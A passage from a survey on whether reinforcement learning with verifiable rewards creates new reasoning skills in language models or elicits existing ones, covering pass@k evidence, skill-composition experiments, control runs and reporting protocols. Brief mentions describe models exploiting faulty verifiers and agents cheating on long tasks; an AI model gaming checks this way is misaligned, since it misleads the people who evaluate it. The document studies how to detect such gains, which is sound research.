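| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 49.8% | 95.4% | 95.6% | 96.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.7% | 94.1% | 92.4% | 95.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.3% | 91.7% | 96.4% | 94.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 9.2% | 73.6% | 55.4% | 88.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 15.2% | 78.2% | 84.2% | 85.6% |

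The starting scores are implausibly low. Other groups measured Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at 36.8% and 43.6% with one attempt. The last model in the table was trained on R1's solutions. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested a similar model with 1.5 billion parameters and it scored 84.9% with one attempt, so it is hard to believe that the larger model in the table needs 256 attempts to reach 78.2%. Cai and colleagues don't report a token limit for the answers. If the limit was short, the curriculum may have taught these models to finish within it, which would raise pass@256 without teaching them any new mathematics.

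Cai and colleagues also count individual problems. The five starting models left 538 problem-and-model pairs unsolved in 256 attempts. The curriculum made 226 of these solvable, while 38 pairs that had been solved became unsolved. The starting models did not get a second set of attempts, so some of the 226 are probably luck. The count for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also doesn't match the published scores, because it lists 86 unsolved problems at the start and the pass@256 figures imply 53.

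Even if the gains are real, reinforcement learning may not have caused them. Over three rounds, each model learned from between 60 and 103 solutions written by a stronger model, and the experiment did not include a run with those solutions but without GRPO. The full curriculum may well extend what a model can solve, but that would also fit the view that new solution methods have to come from outside the model and that reinforcement learning then makes them reliable.

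### Composing functions that the model already knows

Nobody knows exactly which skills a pretrained model had before an experiment. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) reduced this uncertainty in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* by inventing the skills. They wrote 25 functions that transform text strings and gave them meaningless names. For example, func_16 removes repeated neighbouring characters and func_15 puts each character in brackets, so func_15(func_16("aab")) gives «a»«b».

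In the first stage, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned what each function does. It saw the definitions while generating practice solutions, but the researchers removed them before training on those solutions, so the model had to remember the functions by name. In the second stage, it saw only the names. Yuan and colleagues compared three kinds of training:

- reinforcement learning on single functions;
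- reinforcement learning on pairs, such as func_15(func_16(x));
- rejection fine-tuning on the same pairs, in which the model imitates those of its own answers that were correct.

The second stage used only some of the functions, and the test used combinations of the others. After reinforcement learning on single functions, the model solved about 90% of single-function problems, but fewer than 25% of pairs and almost none of the longer combinations. Reinforcement learning on pairs raised accuracy to 64% on pairs and 27% on combinations of three, which had never appeared in training. Rejection fine-tuning reached only 15% on pairs and at most 2.6% on combinations of three.

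The pass@k curves also differed from those of Yue and colleagues. On pairs of functions, the starting model caught up as k grew. On combinations of five functions, the trained model's lead widened from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024 attempts. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the usual benchmarks hide new skills because starting models already solve most of the questions when given many attempts.

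Training on pairs also changed the kinds of mistakes the model made. Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted the model's answers to three-function problems by type of error. Before the training, the model ignored part of the combination in more than half of its answers and misread the nesting in more than a third. Afterwards, it never ignored the combination, and most of its errors came from applying a single function wrongly.

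The skill also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver uses arithmetic to combine given numbers into a target. Among models that had learned Countdown's basic steps, training on string pairs raised accuracy on three-number puzzles from about 17% to 35%. A model that had learned to combine string functions but not Countdown's basic steps failed completely.

One objection is that longer combinations may only test whether a model can handle more steps. Park, Kaur and Arora, in *How does RL induce skill composition?*, warn that researchers often confuse this with combining skills in new ways. The unfamiliar functions and the transfer to Countdown make it unlikely that length explains the whole result. A stronger objection is that Llama was trained on a great deal of computer code, which is full of nested functions. It may already have been able to work through them, and RL may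 only have led it to do so here.

Other experiments limit this result. In *OMEGA* (2025), which introduced the maths collection of the same name, reinforcement learning taught models separate maths skills, often to an accuracy above 69%, but rarely helped with problems that needed two of the skills together. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the training, which did not reward combining skills. *Select and Improve* (2026) is harder to reconcile with the result. Its model first learned separate operations in a number system through fine-tuning, then trained with reinforcement learning on chains of three to five operations. Reinforcement learning worked if the fine-tuning had included some chains of two operations, and had no effect otherwise.

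The difference may come from the difficulty of the training problems. Yuan and colleagues rewarded their model for combining pairs of operations, which the starting model could already do in many attempts. A model that has never combined two operations probably completes a chain of three so rarely that it would earn almost no reward.

### A model pretrained only on rewrite rules

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) removed the doubt about pretraining by pretraining a small model from scratch. The model learned from chains of rewrites in an artificial language of 20 symbols. Each rule replaces a symbol with a string, or the string with the symbol. If the rules are c → ae and a → bc, the model can shorten "bae" to "bc" and then to "a". Every step in the pretraining data applied only one rule.

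The model then had to reduce long strings to one symbol. It earned a reward if the output had the right form and ended with the right symbol, even if the steps in between were invalid. Answers could have at most 256 tokens. At difficulty 1, a solution that takes one step at a time fits within the limit. At difficulty 2 it is one step too long, and each higher level adds another step. Training covered difficulties 1 to 3, and the test had 16 new problems at each of five levels.

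| Difficulty | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved by the starting model in 1,024 attempts | 62.5% | 18.8% | 6.3% | 0% | 0% |

After reinforcement learning, the model solved problems at the two hardest levels within 16 attempts. Rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first but levelled off early, and the gap between the two methods was largest on the hardest problems.

Because the rules are known, Abdulsalam and colleagues could check every step. At first, reinforcement learning made the model better at single steps. After about 5,000 training iterations, the model increasingly used shortcuts that merge several steps, such as going directly from "bae" to "a", and by about 12,500 iterations these outnumbered the single steps. The model reused the same shortcuts on new problems. A run in *Spurious Rewards* lasted 300 training steps, so it would have ended long before this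 change, although training steps in such different set-ups are not directly comparable.

Rejection fine-tuning also led the model to try many shortcuts, but most were invalid. A short calculation explains why GRPO is more selective. Suppose n of the G rollouts in a group succeed, and some feature appears in k⁺ of the successes and k⁻ of the failures. The pressure GRPO puts on that feature has the same sign as

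k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n)

Suppose 4 of 16 rollouts succeed, and an invalid shortcut appears in two of the successes and six of the failures. The shortcut's rate among successes minus its rate among failures is 2/4 − 6/12 = 0, so GRPO does not reinforce it. Rejection fine-tuning discards the failures and trains the model to copy the successes, including the shortcut.

The shortcuts still depended on pretraining. They never became common when the pretraining data contained few runs of consecutive shortening steps, and adding more non-consecutive shortening steps did not help. Reinforcement learning therefore built the shortcuts out of short sequences that the model had learned in pretraining.

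The experiment by Abdulsalam and colleagues is the clearest evidence that reinforcement learning can produce a procedure missing from the pretraining data, in this case a shortcut. It is less clear what the experiment shows about the starting model's limits, because the hard problems are hard only under the token limit. With room for a few more steps, the starting model might solve many of them by the long route, but the paper does not report that test.

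They found the same pattern in Qwen3-4B, which learned to simplify logic circuits. Fine-tuning taught it the meaning of unfamiliar gate names and how to remove one gate at a time. After GRPO, it solved 57 of 160 problems that were too long to solve one gate at a time, each within 16 attempts. The fine-tuned model rarely solved any of them, even with 1,024 attempts. The GRPO-trained model also used a shortcut that training had never required, and applied it correctly on seven of nine circuits. It never used another shortcut, which had a different structure, on the 11 circuits where that one would have worked. Qwen may have known such simplifications from pretraining and learned to apply them to the new names, so the model trained from scratch is stronger evidence of a new skill.

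### When having the parts is not enough

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) argues that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on whether the starting model can carry out each part of a solution and whether it ever produces a complete one. If it does both, training amplifies existing successes. If it can carry out the parts but rarely produces a complete solution, training may teach it to combine them. If it cannot carry out one of the parts, it needs other training first.

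Qu tested this with two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the sum. Applying F to 52714 gives 27145, and applying G to that result gives 57145. Each problem required two to four operations, including both F and G. Three small models learned different combinations of skills, then received identical GRPO training. The table gives the share of single attempts that were correct before and after GRPO.

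| What the model had learned | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, plus 100 combined examples | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
| F and G, plus 300 combined examples | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

In the second row, before GRPO, all three models performed both operations almost perfectly but solved none of 150 test problems in 64 attempts each. Two learned nothing from GRPO, while Gemma learned to solve nearly half. Qu found that Gemma had already solved six of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts before GRPO. If it solved each of the six only once, that is one success in about 21,000 attempts. Those few successes may have been enough to start the learning, though Qu looked for them only after seeing the result.

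The experiment also shows how hard it is to tell which parts a model has learned. Some models saw G only inside 300 combined examples. They almost always failed to perform G alone, but they sometimes used it correctly within a longer solution, and GRPO raised their scores to between 17% and 40%. Testing the parts separately would have wrongly suggested that these models could not learn the task.

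### Does a new combination count as a new ability?

A model that becomes more reliable at each step can start to complete long tasks that it almost never completed before. If it gains this reliability from two-step problems, which it solves often enough to earn rewards, it may also solve five-step problems that its training never included.

The best argument for calling this a new ability is that nobody could have obtained those solutions from the starting model with a reasonable amount of compute. The trained model also handles functions, lengths and even puzzles that its training did not include, so it has learned a general procedure. Requiring the parts to be new as well would set an impossible standard, because every proof and program consists of familiar steps, and a language model gives some probability to all of them from the beginning. That requirement would also make the claim of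 a new ability untestable.

Sceptics can accept all of this and still call it elicitation. They can argue that the model could already choose the right operation some of the time, that training made it do so more often, and that the starting model determines how far reinforcement learning can go. Several results support this view. Two of Qu's three models gained nothing although they had every part, and the rewrite shortcuts appeared only after the right kind of pretraining. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that models trained on programming problems combined their skills on new ones, but their scores stayed near zero when a problem required a different kind of solution.

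The combinations count as a new ability if that means solving problems the starting model could not solve within a stated budget. The sceptics have a stronger case about the effect of further training. That reinforcement learning can combine skills gives little reason to expect it to supply a missing one, and in these experiments it did not. Anyone forecasting the effect of more training therefore needs to know which skills the model has and whether it ever combines them.

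### Larger models and open problems

The models in these experiments have at most 14 billion parameters, and most received far less training than the ProRL model. Larger experiments could strengthen or weaken the case that training adds new skills. A larger model has more skills to combine and may succeed often enough on hard problems to learn from them. Longer runs may matter too, since the rewrite shortcuts appeared late, which suggests that short runs can miss important changes. But a stronger starting model leaves fewer problems unsolved, which makes new abilities harder to detect. In the tests by Wu, Xuan and colleagues, the 14-billion-parameter models gained only 8 and 16 questions, and lost few.

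The most advanced models can do more than reproduce known answers. In October 2026, OpenAI published machine-checked proofs of open problems. These problems had no published proofs for a model to recall, and a lucky guess would not produce a complete proof.

Such proofs do not show whether the skill came from pretraining, from imitating worked solutions or from reinforcement learning, and a large amount of computation during the search may also have contributed. To separate these, researchers would need to give the same problem to a copy of the model from just before reinforcement learning, with the same tools and computation. If that copy found a proof, reinforcement learning was not necessary. Failure would be weaker evidence, because each attempt takes a lot of computation and researchers could make only a few. Even ten failures would leave a success rate of up to 26% plausible.

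Qu proposes a measurement that needs fewer attempts. The tester gives the earlier model the first t steps of a correct solution and records H(t), the chance that it completes the rest. The difference H(t) − H(0) is the improvement from this help. If the earlier model could finish the solution from many points but never from the beginning, it probably had most of the necessary skills but could not combine them. It probably lacked some necessary skill if it still failed when given most of the solution.

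## What each accounting method can and cannot show

Each accounting method can reveal some of the seven sources of a gain but not others. For example, giving an earlier model part of a solution can help identify a missing skill, but it cannot expose a leaked test question or a faulty verifier. The methods also require very different amounts of compute. Each of Shao and colleagues' training runs took about 192 GPU-hours and generated about 307,000 rollouts, while testing two models on MATH-500 with ten answers per question requires 10,000 answers, about 3% as many.

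| Method | What it detects | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-measured starting score | Points that a better prompt, temperature or token limit recovers without training | Points that the same change would add to the trained model, unless the tester retests both | A few thousand answers |
| Repeated seeds with pairing | Luck in the sampled answers and, if the training is repeated too, in the training run | Errors that recur in every run, such as a bad prompt | About ten times one test, plus a full run for each extra training seed |
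| Format-only control | Gains from putting the answer where the verifier looks | Changes of method that arrive together with the format | Almost nothing for rescoring stored answers, a full run for training on a format reward |
| Random-reward control | Gains that need no information about the right answers | Whether the remaining gain is new ability or elicitation | Three to five full runs |
| Clean test | Gains that depend on recalled questions or answers | Practice on similar questions, and small gains if the test is short | One more test, plus the work of writing questions if none exist |
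| Repaired verifier | Credit for wrong answers that the old verifier accepted | Faults in the repair | Low for a few bad unit tests, high if people must check answers |
| Pass@k curve | Problems that the starting model already solves in k attempts | Success rates far below 1/k, and lucky guesses | 128,000 answers per model for MATH-500 at k = 256 |
| Controlled pretraining | Procedures that were absent from the pretraining data | Whether large models trained on ordinary text behave the same way | Low for a toy model, prohibitive for a large one |

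Computing the pass@k curve involves no training, but it requires generating many answers. Testing both models on MATH-500 at k = 256 takes more than 80% as many answers as the training run.

Repairing a verifier can be cheap. Gupta and Joshi cite an automated procedure that repaired 9 of 11 exploitable coding tasks for $3.60. But in the same study, 61.9% of the repair tests that a language model wrote were defective, so someone has to check that a repaired test still accepts correct solutions.

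### One gain, counted three ways

Training on correct answers took Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 49.4% to 78.5% on MATH-500, a gain of 29.1 points. The gain is 14.2 points when measured from the standardised starting score of 64.3%, and 7.7 points when measured from the 70.8% the same model reached with random rewards.

Subtracting both corrections from the gain counts some points twice. The random-reward run also started at 49.4%, so its 21.4-point gain includes some points that a better prompt would have recovered without training. Subtracting those 21.4 points as well as the 14.9 points for the better starting score would leave a gain of −7.2 points, as though correct rewards had made the model worse. But the trained model finished above both the better starting score of 64.3% and the random-reward run's final score of 70.8%.

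If random rewards recover everything that the better test setup recovers, the 29.1 points split into 14.9 from the setup, 6.5 that random rewards add to it, and 7.7 that correct rewards add to that. Some evidence supports this overlap. The forced Python opening raised the starting score about as much as the standardised setup did, and random rewards also made the model write more code. Shao and colleagues also trained the model with several prompts. With three of them, it started at 49.4%, 55.8% and 63.2% but finished at similar scores. If all three runs had finished at 78.5%, the gain would have been 29.1, 22.7 or 15.3 points, depending only on the prompt. The researchers suspect that reinforcement learning can bring out most of what a prompt can.

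The split is still only an illustration, because 64.3% and 78.5% come from different test setups. When Shao and colleagues used the prompt from the standardised tests in their own setup, the starting model scored 61.6%, and with meaningless filler text it scored 68.8%. Starting from 68.8%, the three parts would be 19.4, 2.0 and 7.7 points. The last part, the lead of correct rewards over random ones, does not depend on the starting score but does depend on when training stops. At step 150, it was 13.2 points.

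A proper account needs the trained model's score in the standardised setup, which nobody has published. The closest substitute is Hochlehnert and colleagues' test of three other models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which gained between 12.2 and 15.1 points. Tu and colleagues tested one of these, Oat-Zero, in their own setup, where it scored 79.2% on MATH problems, 11.5 points above the starting model's 67.7%. But Oat-Zero's scores on all six of their benchmarks correspond to whole numbers of correctly answered questions, which an average over 32 sampled answers would rarely produce. Oat-Zero probably gave one answer per question, or the same answer every time, so even this comparison may have used different sampling settings for the two models.

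The 7.7 points are also a net figure. The model trained on correct answers must have solved some questions that the random-reward model failed. These make up at least 7.7% of all questions, but could make up as much as 29.2% if it also failed many that the random-reward model solved. Finding the true share requires both models' results on each question.

Neither the 14.2-point nor the 7.7-point remainder measures new ability. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete more than half of the MATH-500 questions word for word, so part of either remainder may be recall. Elicitation probably accounts for much of the rest. In tests by Yue and colleagues, the related Qwen2.5-7B solved 96.2% of MATH-500 within 256 attempts before any reinforcement learning. If Qwen2.5-Math-7B is similar, fewer than 4 points of any gain could come from questions it could not solve in 256 attempts before training.

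### Reweighting a model's range or widening it

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) distinguishes elicitation from new ability more formally. It defines a model's "accessible support" as the set of behaviours the model can produce in practice with finite resources. Training that changes the probabilities of behaviours inside this set is elicitation, and training that changes the set itself is creation. By this definition, the training method alone does not show which of the two occurred. Supervised fine-tuning can create a capability if its examples contain solutions the model could not have reached, and reinforcement learning can merely elicit one.

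Their formal statement starts from a common training objective:

maximise (average reward under q) − β × KL(q ‖ p₀)

Here p₀ is the starting model's distribution over answers and q is the trained model's. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q has moved from p₀, and β sets the penalty for moving. For a question x and an answer y with reward R(x, y), the best possible q is

q(y | x) = p₀(y | x) × exp(R(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

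where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training therefore multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that depends on its reward.

With a reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, the odds of a right answer rise by a factor of exp(1/β), which is about 22,000 when β is 0.1. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts would then solve it about 96% of the time, while one that solves it once in a million would reach only about 2%. If the starting probability is exactly zero, it stays at zero. A large jump in pass@1 can therefore come entirely from reweighting answers the model could already produce.

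Li and Liu distinguish four cases:

- **Basins:** the starting model already produces the behaviour reliably, and training only stabilises it. Answer format is often an example.
- **Tails:** the behaviour is rare but turns up in a larger sample, so training can amplify it.
- **Barriers:** success requires a series of unlikely steps. Li and Liu argue that training must then change how the model generates its attempts, for example through search, tools or rewards for intermediate steps.
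- **Unsupported behaviours:** the starting model never produces them, so training has to bring in new information.

The formula covers less of actual practice than it seems to. Shao and colleagues, for example, trained without a KL penalty. As β approaches zero, the factor grows without limit, and the formula would allow any success rate above zero to approach 100%. Training is then limited by whether the model ever produces a correct rollout. The formula also treats each question separately, whereas a model uses the same parameters for all of them. In the experiments with invented string functions, rewarding a model for combining two functions also improved its performance on combinations of three or more.

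Li and Liu report no experiments, but they suggest a useful comparison. Reinforcement learning often beats ordinary supervised fine-tuning because the verifier picks out rare successes, so a fairer baseline would be fine-tuning on samples selected by the same verifier. Yuan, Chen and colleagues ran essentially this comparison with their string functions. Reinforcement learning did much better, so selecting good samples was not enough to explain its gain.

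### Can anyone measure the range?

Li and Liu describe accessible support as a diagnostic concept without a unique estimator. It depends on the model, the sampling method, the success test and the compute budget. A tester who fixes all four can measure it. Suppose a problem counts as accessible if the model has at least a 50% chance of solving it within 1,024 attempts. The model then needs a success rate of about one in 1,500 per attempt. With 2,048 attempts, the required rate falls to about one in 3,000, and some problems become accessible although the model has not changed. A different prompt can also make problems accessible or inaccessible.

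The definition has a more serious problem. Li and Liu include "optimization" among the finite budgets that determine what a model can reach. If that covers the training under study, everything the training achieves was accessible from the start, and creation becomes impossible by definition. For the distinction to remain useful, the budget should include sampling from the starting model with various prompts but exclude the training being evaluated.

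Mao and colleagues' "reachability" avoids this difficulty by deliberately including further training. It does not show which problems a model could already solve, so a model can have high reachability and low pass@k, as OLMo seemed to at some checkpoints.

### Three requirements for reporting results

In a position paper from September 2025, Tu and colleagues propose a minimum standard for claims about RLVR.

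The first requirement is to test the starting and trained models with matched budgets, meaning the same sampling settings and number of attempts. Authors should also plot accuracy against the number of attempts, k, and report at least three seeds with their variation. The whole curve matters because the gap between the models can shrink as k grows. In data from Hochlehnert and colleagues, DeepScaleR led its starting model on AIME'24 by 9.0 points with one attempt, 0.6 with five and 0.2 with ten.

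Tu and colleagues also tested 39 models or model settings under shared conditions, which took about 3,500 GPU-hours on H100 processors, or roughly 90 per entry. These are some of the results for starting models and their trained versions:

| Starting model and trained version | AIME'24 | AIME'25 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B → Oat-Zero | 15.6% → 26.7% | 6.6% → 6.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B → Open-RS3 | 31.2% → 30.9% | 24.1% → 24.8% |
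| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B → DeepScaleR | 31.2% → 38.5% | 24.1% → 30.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B → ProRL, version 2 | 31.2% → 51.8% | 24.1% → 32.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B → DAPO | 15.6% → 51.6% | 9.2% → 37.0% |

The conclusion that widely cited gaps shrink or disappear under such controls holds for Open-RS3, and for Oat-Zero on the newer exam. It doesn't hold for every recipe, since DAPO gained almost 28 points on AIME'25.

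The second requirement covers calibration and grading by language models. A model can raise its score by answering questions it used to decline. Suppose it attempts 60 of 100 questions and gets 30 right. After training, it attempts all 100, gets the same 30 right and adds 4 more. Its score rises by 4 points, but its wrong answers rise from 30 to 66. Authors should report how many questions each model attempted, its accuracy on the questions both attempted, and how well its confidence matches its accuracy. If a language model grades the answers, they should regrade the same answers with several versions of the grading prompt.

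The evidence that reinforcement learning causes this problem is mixed. On a set of factual questions, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct left 1,136 unanswered. A model of the same size distilled from R1 left 102 unanswered, and one trained with reinforcement learning left 103, so imitating worked solutions can evidently produce the whole drop. R1 left 81 questions unanswered, compared with 480 for DeepSeek-V3, but its calibration and its accuracy on shared questions were both better. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that such side effects are not unique to RLVR.

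The third requirement is a contamination audit, which includes a search of the training data where available, tests of whether the model can complete partial questions, and at least one clean benchmark. When Tu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 80% of each MATH-500 question, it produced the right final answer for 58.0% of them. It got none right on AIME'25, but this is weak evidence that AIME'25 is clean, since the model solves only about 7% of those questions with the full text. In a more helpful control on factual questions, Qwen reproduced the missing text less often than a Llama model did (12.5% against 19.9%), so it is not better at completing questions in general.

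### A protocol for verifiers

Gupta and Joshi's protocol from October 2026 goes further on the training side. Besides measuring the verifier's error rates on the model's own answers at the start and end of training, authors should report:

- **The verifier's exact version and settings.** Four configurations of widely used maths verifiers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference.
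- **A trusted reward alongside the training reward.** The two can separate during training, as they did in the logic benchmark with the trains.
- **Both the final and the best checkpoint,** with several seeds and with pass@k next to pass@1.
- **Controls with random and format rewards,** on more than one model family and on questions newer than the model.
- **Results for individual problems.** In one study that the survey covers, models lost 21.6% of problems and newly learned only 0.7%, while pass@1 stayed flat or rose.

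When a model supplies its own labels, the protocol also requires the accuracy of the rewards. At the start of one experiment, only 37% of the majority-vote labels were right, but 92% of the rewards were, because wrong answers rarely matched a wrong label and so were still marked wrong. Label accuracy alone would make the method's success look much harder to explain than it is.

### What would still get through

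A paper could meet all three of Tu and colleagues' requirements and still start from an unfair baseline score. They ask for shared settings, but Wu and colleagues found that a chat template lowered Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by more than 20 points before any training. If both the base and trained models use that template, more seeds and a full curve would only measure the wrong gain more precisely. Hochlehnert and colleagues' advice to tune the settings for each model handles this problem better, and Gupta and Joshi's format-reward control would also help catch it.

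The area under the pass@k curve, which Tu and colleagues suggest as a summary, can hide a crossing between two models' curves. In the earlier example of two problems, the curves cross at seven attempts. When scores are averaged over k = 1, 2, 4 and 8, the trained model leads by 49% to 35%. If k keeps doubling up to 256, the starting model leads by 62% to 49%. An author could therefore make either model appear better by choosing the largest k. The curve also counts lucky guesses as successes, however many seeds it includes.

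Neither set of rules covers a badly trained baseline, so the DeepSpeed fault, which weakened a whole series of baselines, would have passed both. Leaked questions can also pass both, because further training can hide a leak from the completion test, as it did with Qwen3-14B.

Both sets of rules also leave room for selective reporting. If a team tries 20 useless variations and each has a 5% chance of appearing to work, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. Zhang's preregistration guards against this, but neither requires it. They also don't require anyone to read agents' transcripts, which is how auditors find much of the cheating on long tasks.

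### An order for the checks

The cheapest checks can remove much of an apparent gain before anyone pays for another training run. A sensible order is:

1. **Rescore the stored answers.** Apply a strict and a lenient answer extractor to both models' outputs, and read a sample. This requires no new answers. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu ask authors to publish their models and individual outputs, which would let outsiders do it too.
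2. **Look for leaked questions.** Run the completion test on the starting model. One short completion per question is enough for a first look.
3. **Retest both models.** Choose the prompt, template and temperature for each model on separate questions. Then sample about ten answers to each test question and calculate a paired error.
4. **Run a clean test** with the same settings, preferably one on which the starting model scores well above zero.
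5. **Audit the verifier.** Have people check a random sample of accepted and rejected answers from both models. For agents, they should read the transcripts.
6. **Sample more on the failures.** Take the problems that only the trained model solves and give the starting model hundreds of fresh attempts at each, with several prompts. Stopping at the first sound solution makes this far cheaper than a full pass@k curve, though it doesn't produce the curve.
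7. **Repeat the training with controls.** Five seeds each for correct, random and format rewards would take about 2,900 GPU-hours at the scale of Shao and colleagues' runs.
8. **Pretrain a small model from scratch** if the question is whether reinforcement learning can produce a particular kind of skill at all.

Someone choosing between two finished models can usually stop after the fifth step, because the size of the difference matters more than its cause. Someone claiming a new ability also needs the sixth. Anyone proposing a new reward or algorithm needs the seventh, because testing a single trained model cannot rule out that another run, or a random reward, would have done as well.
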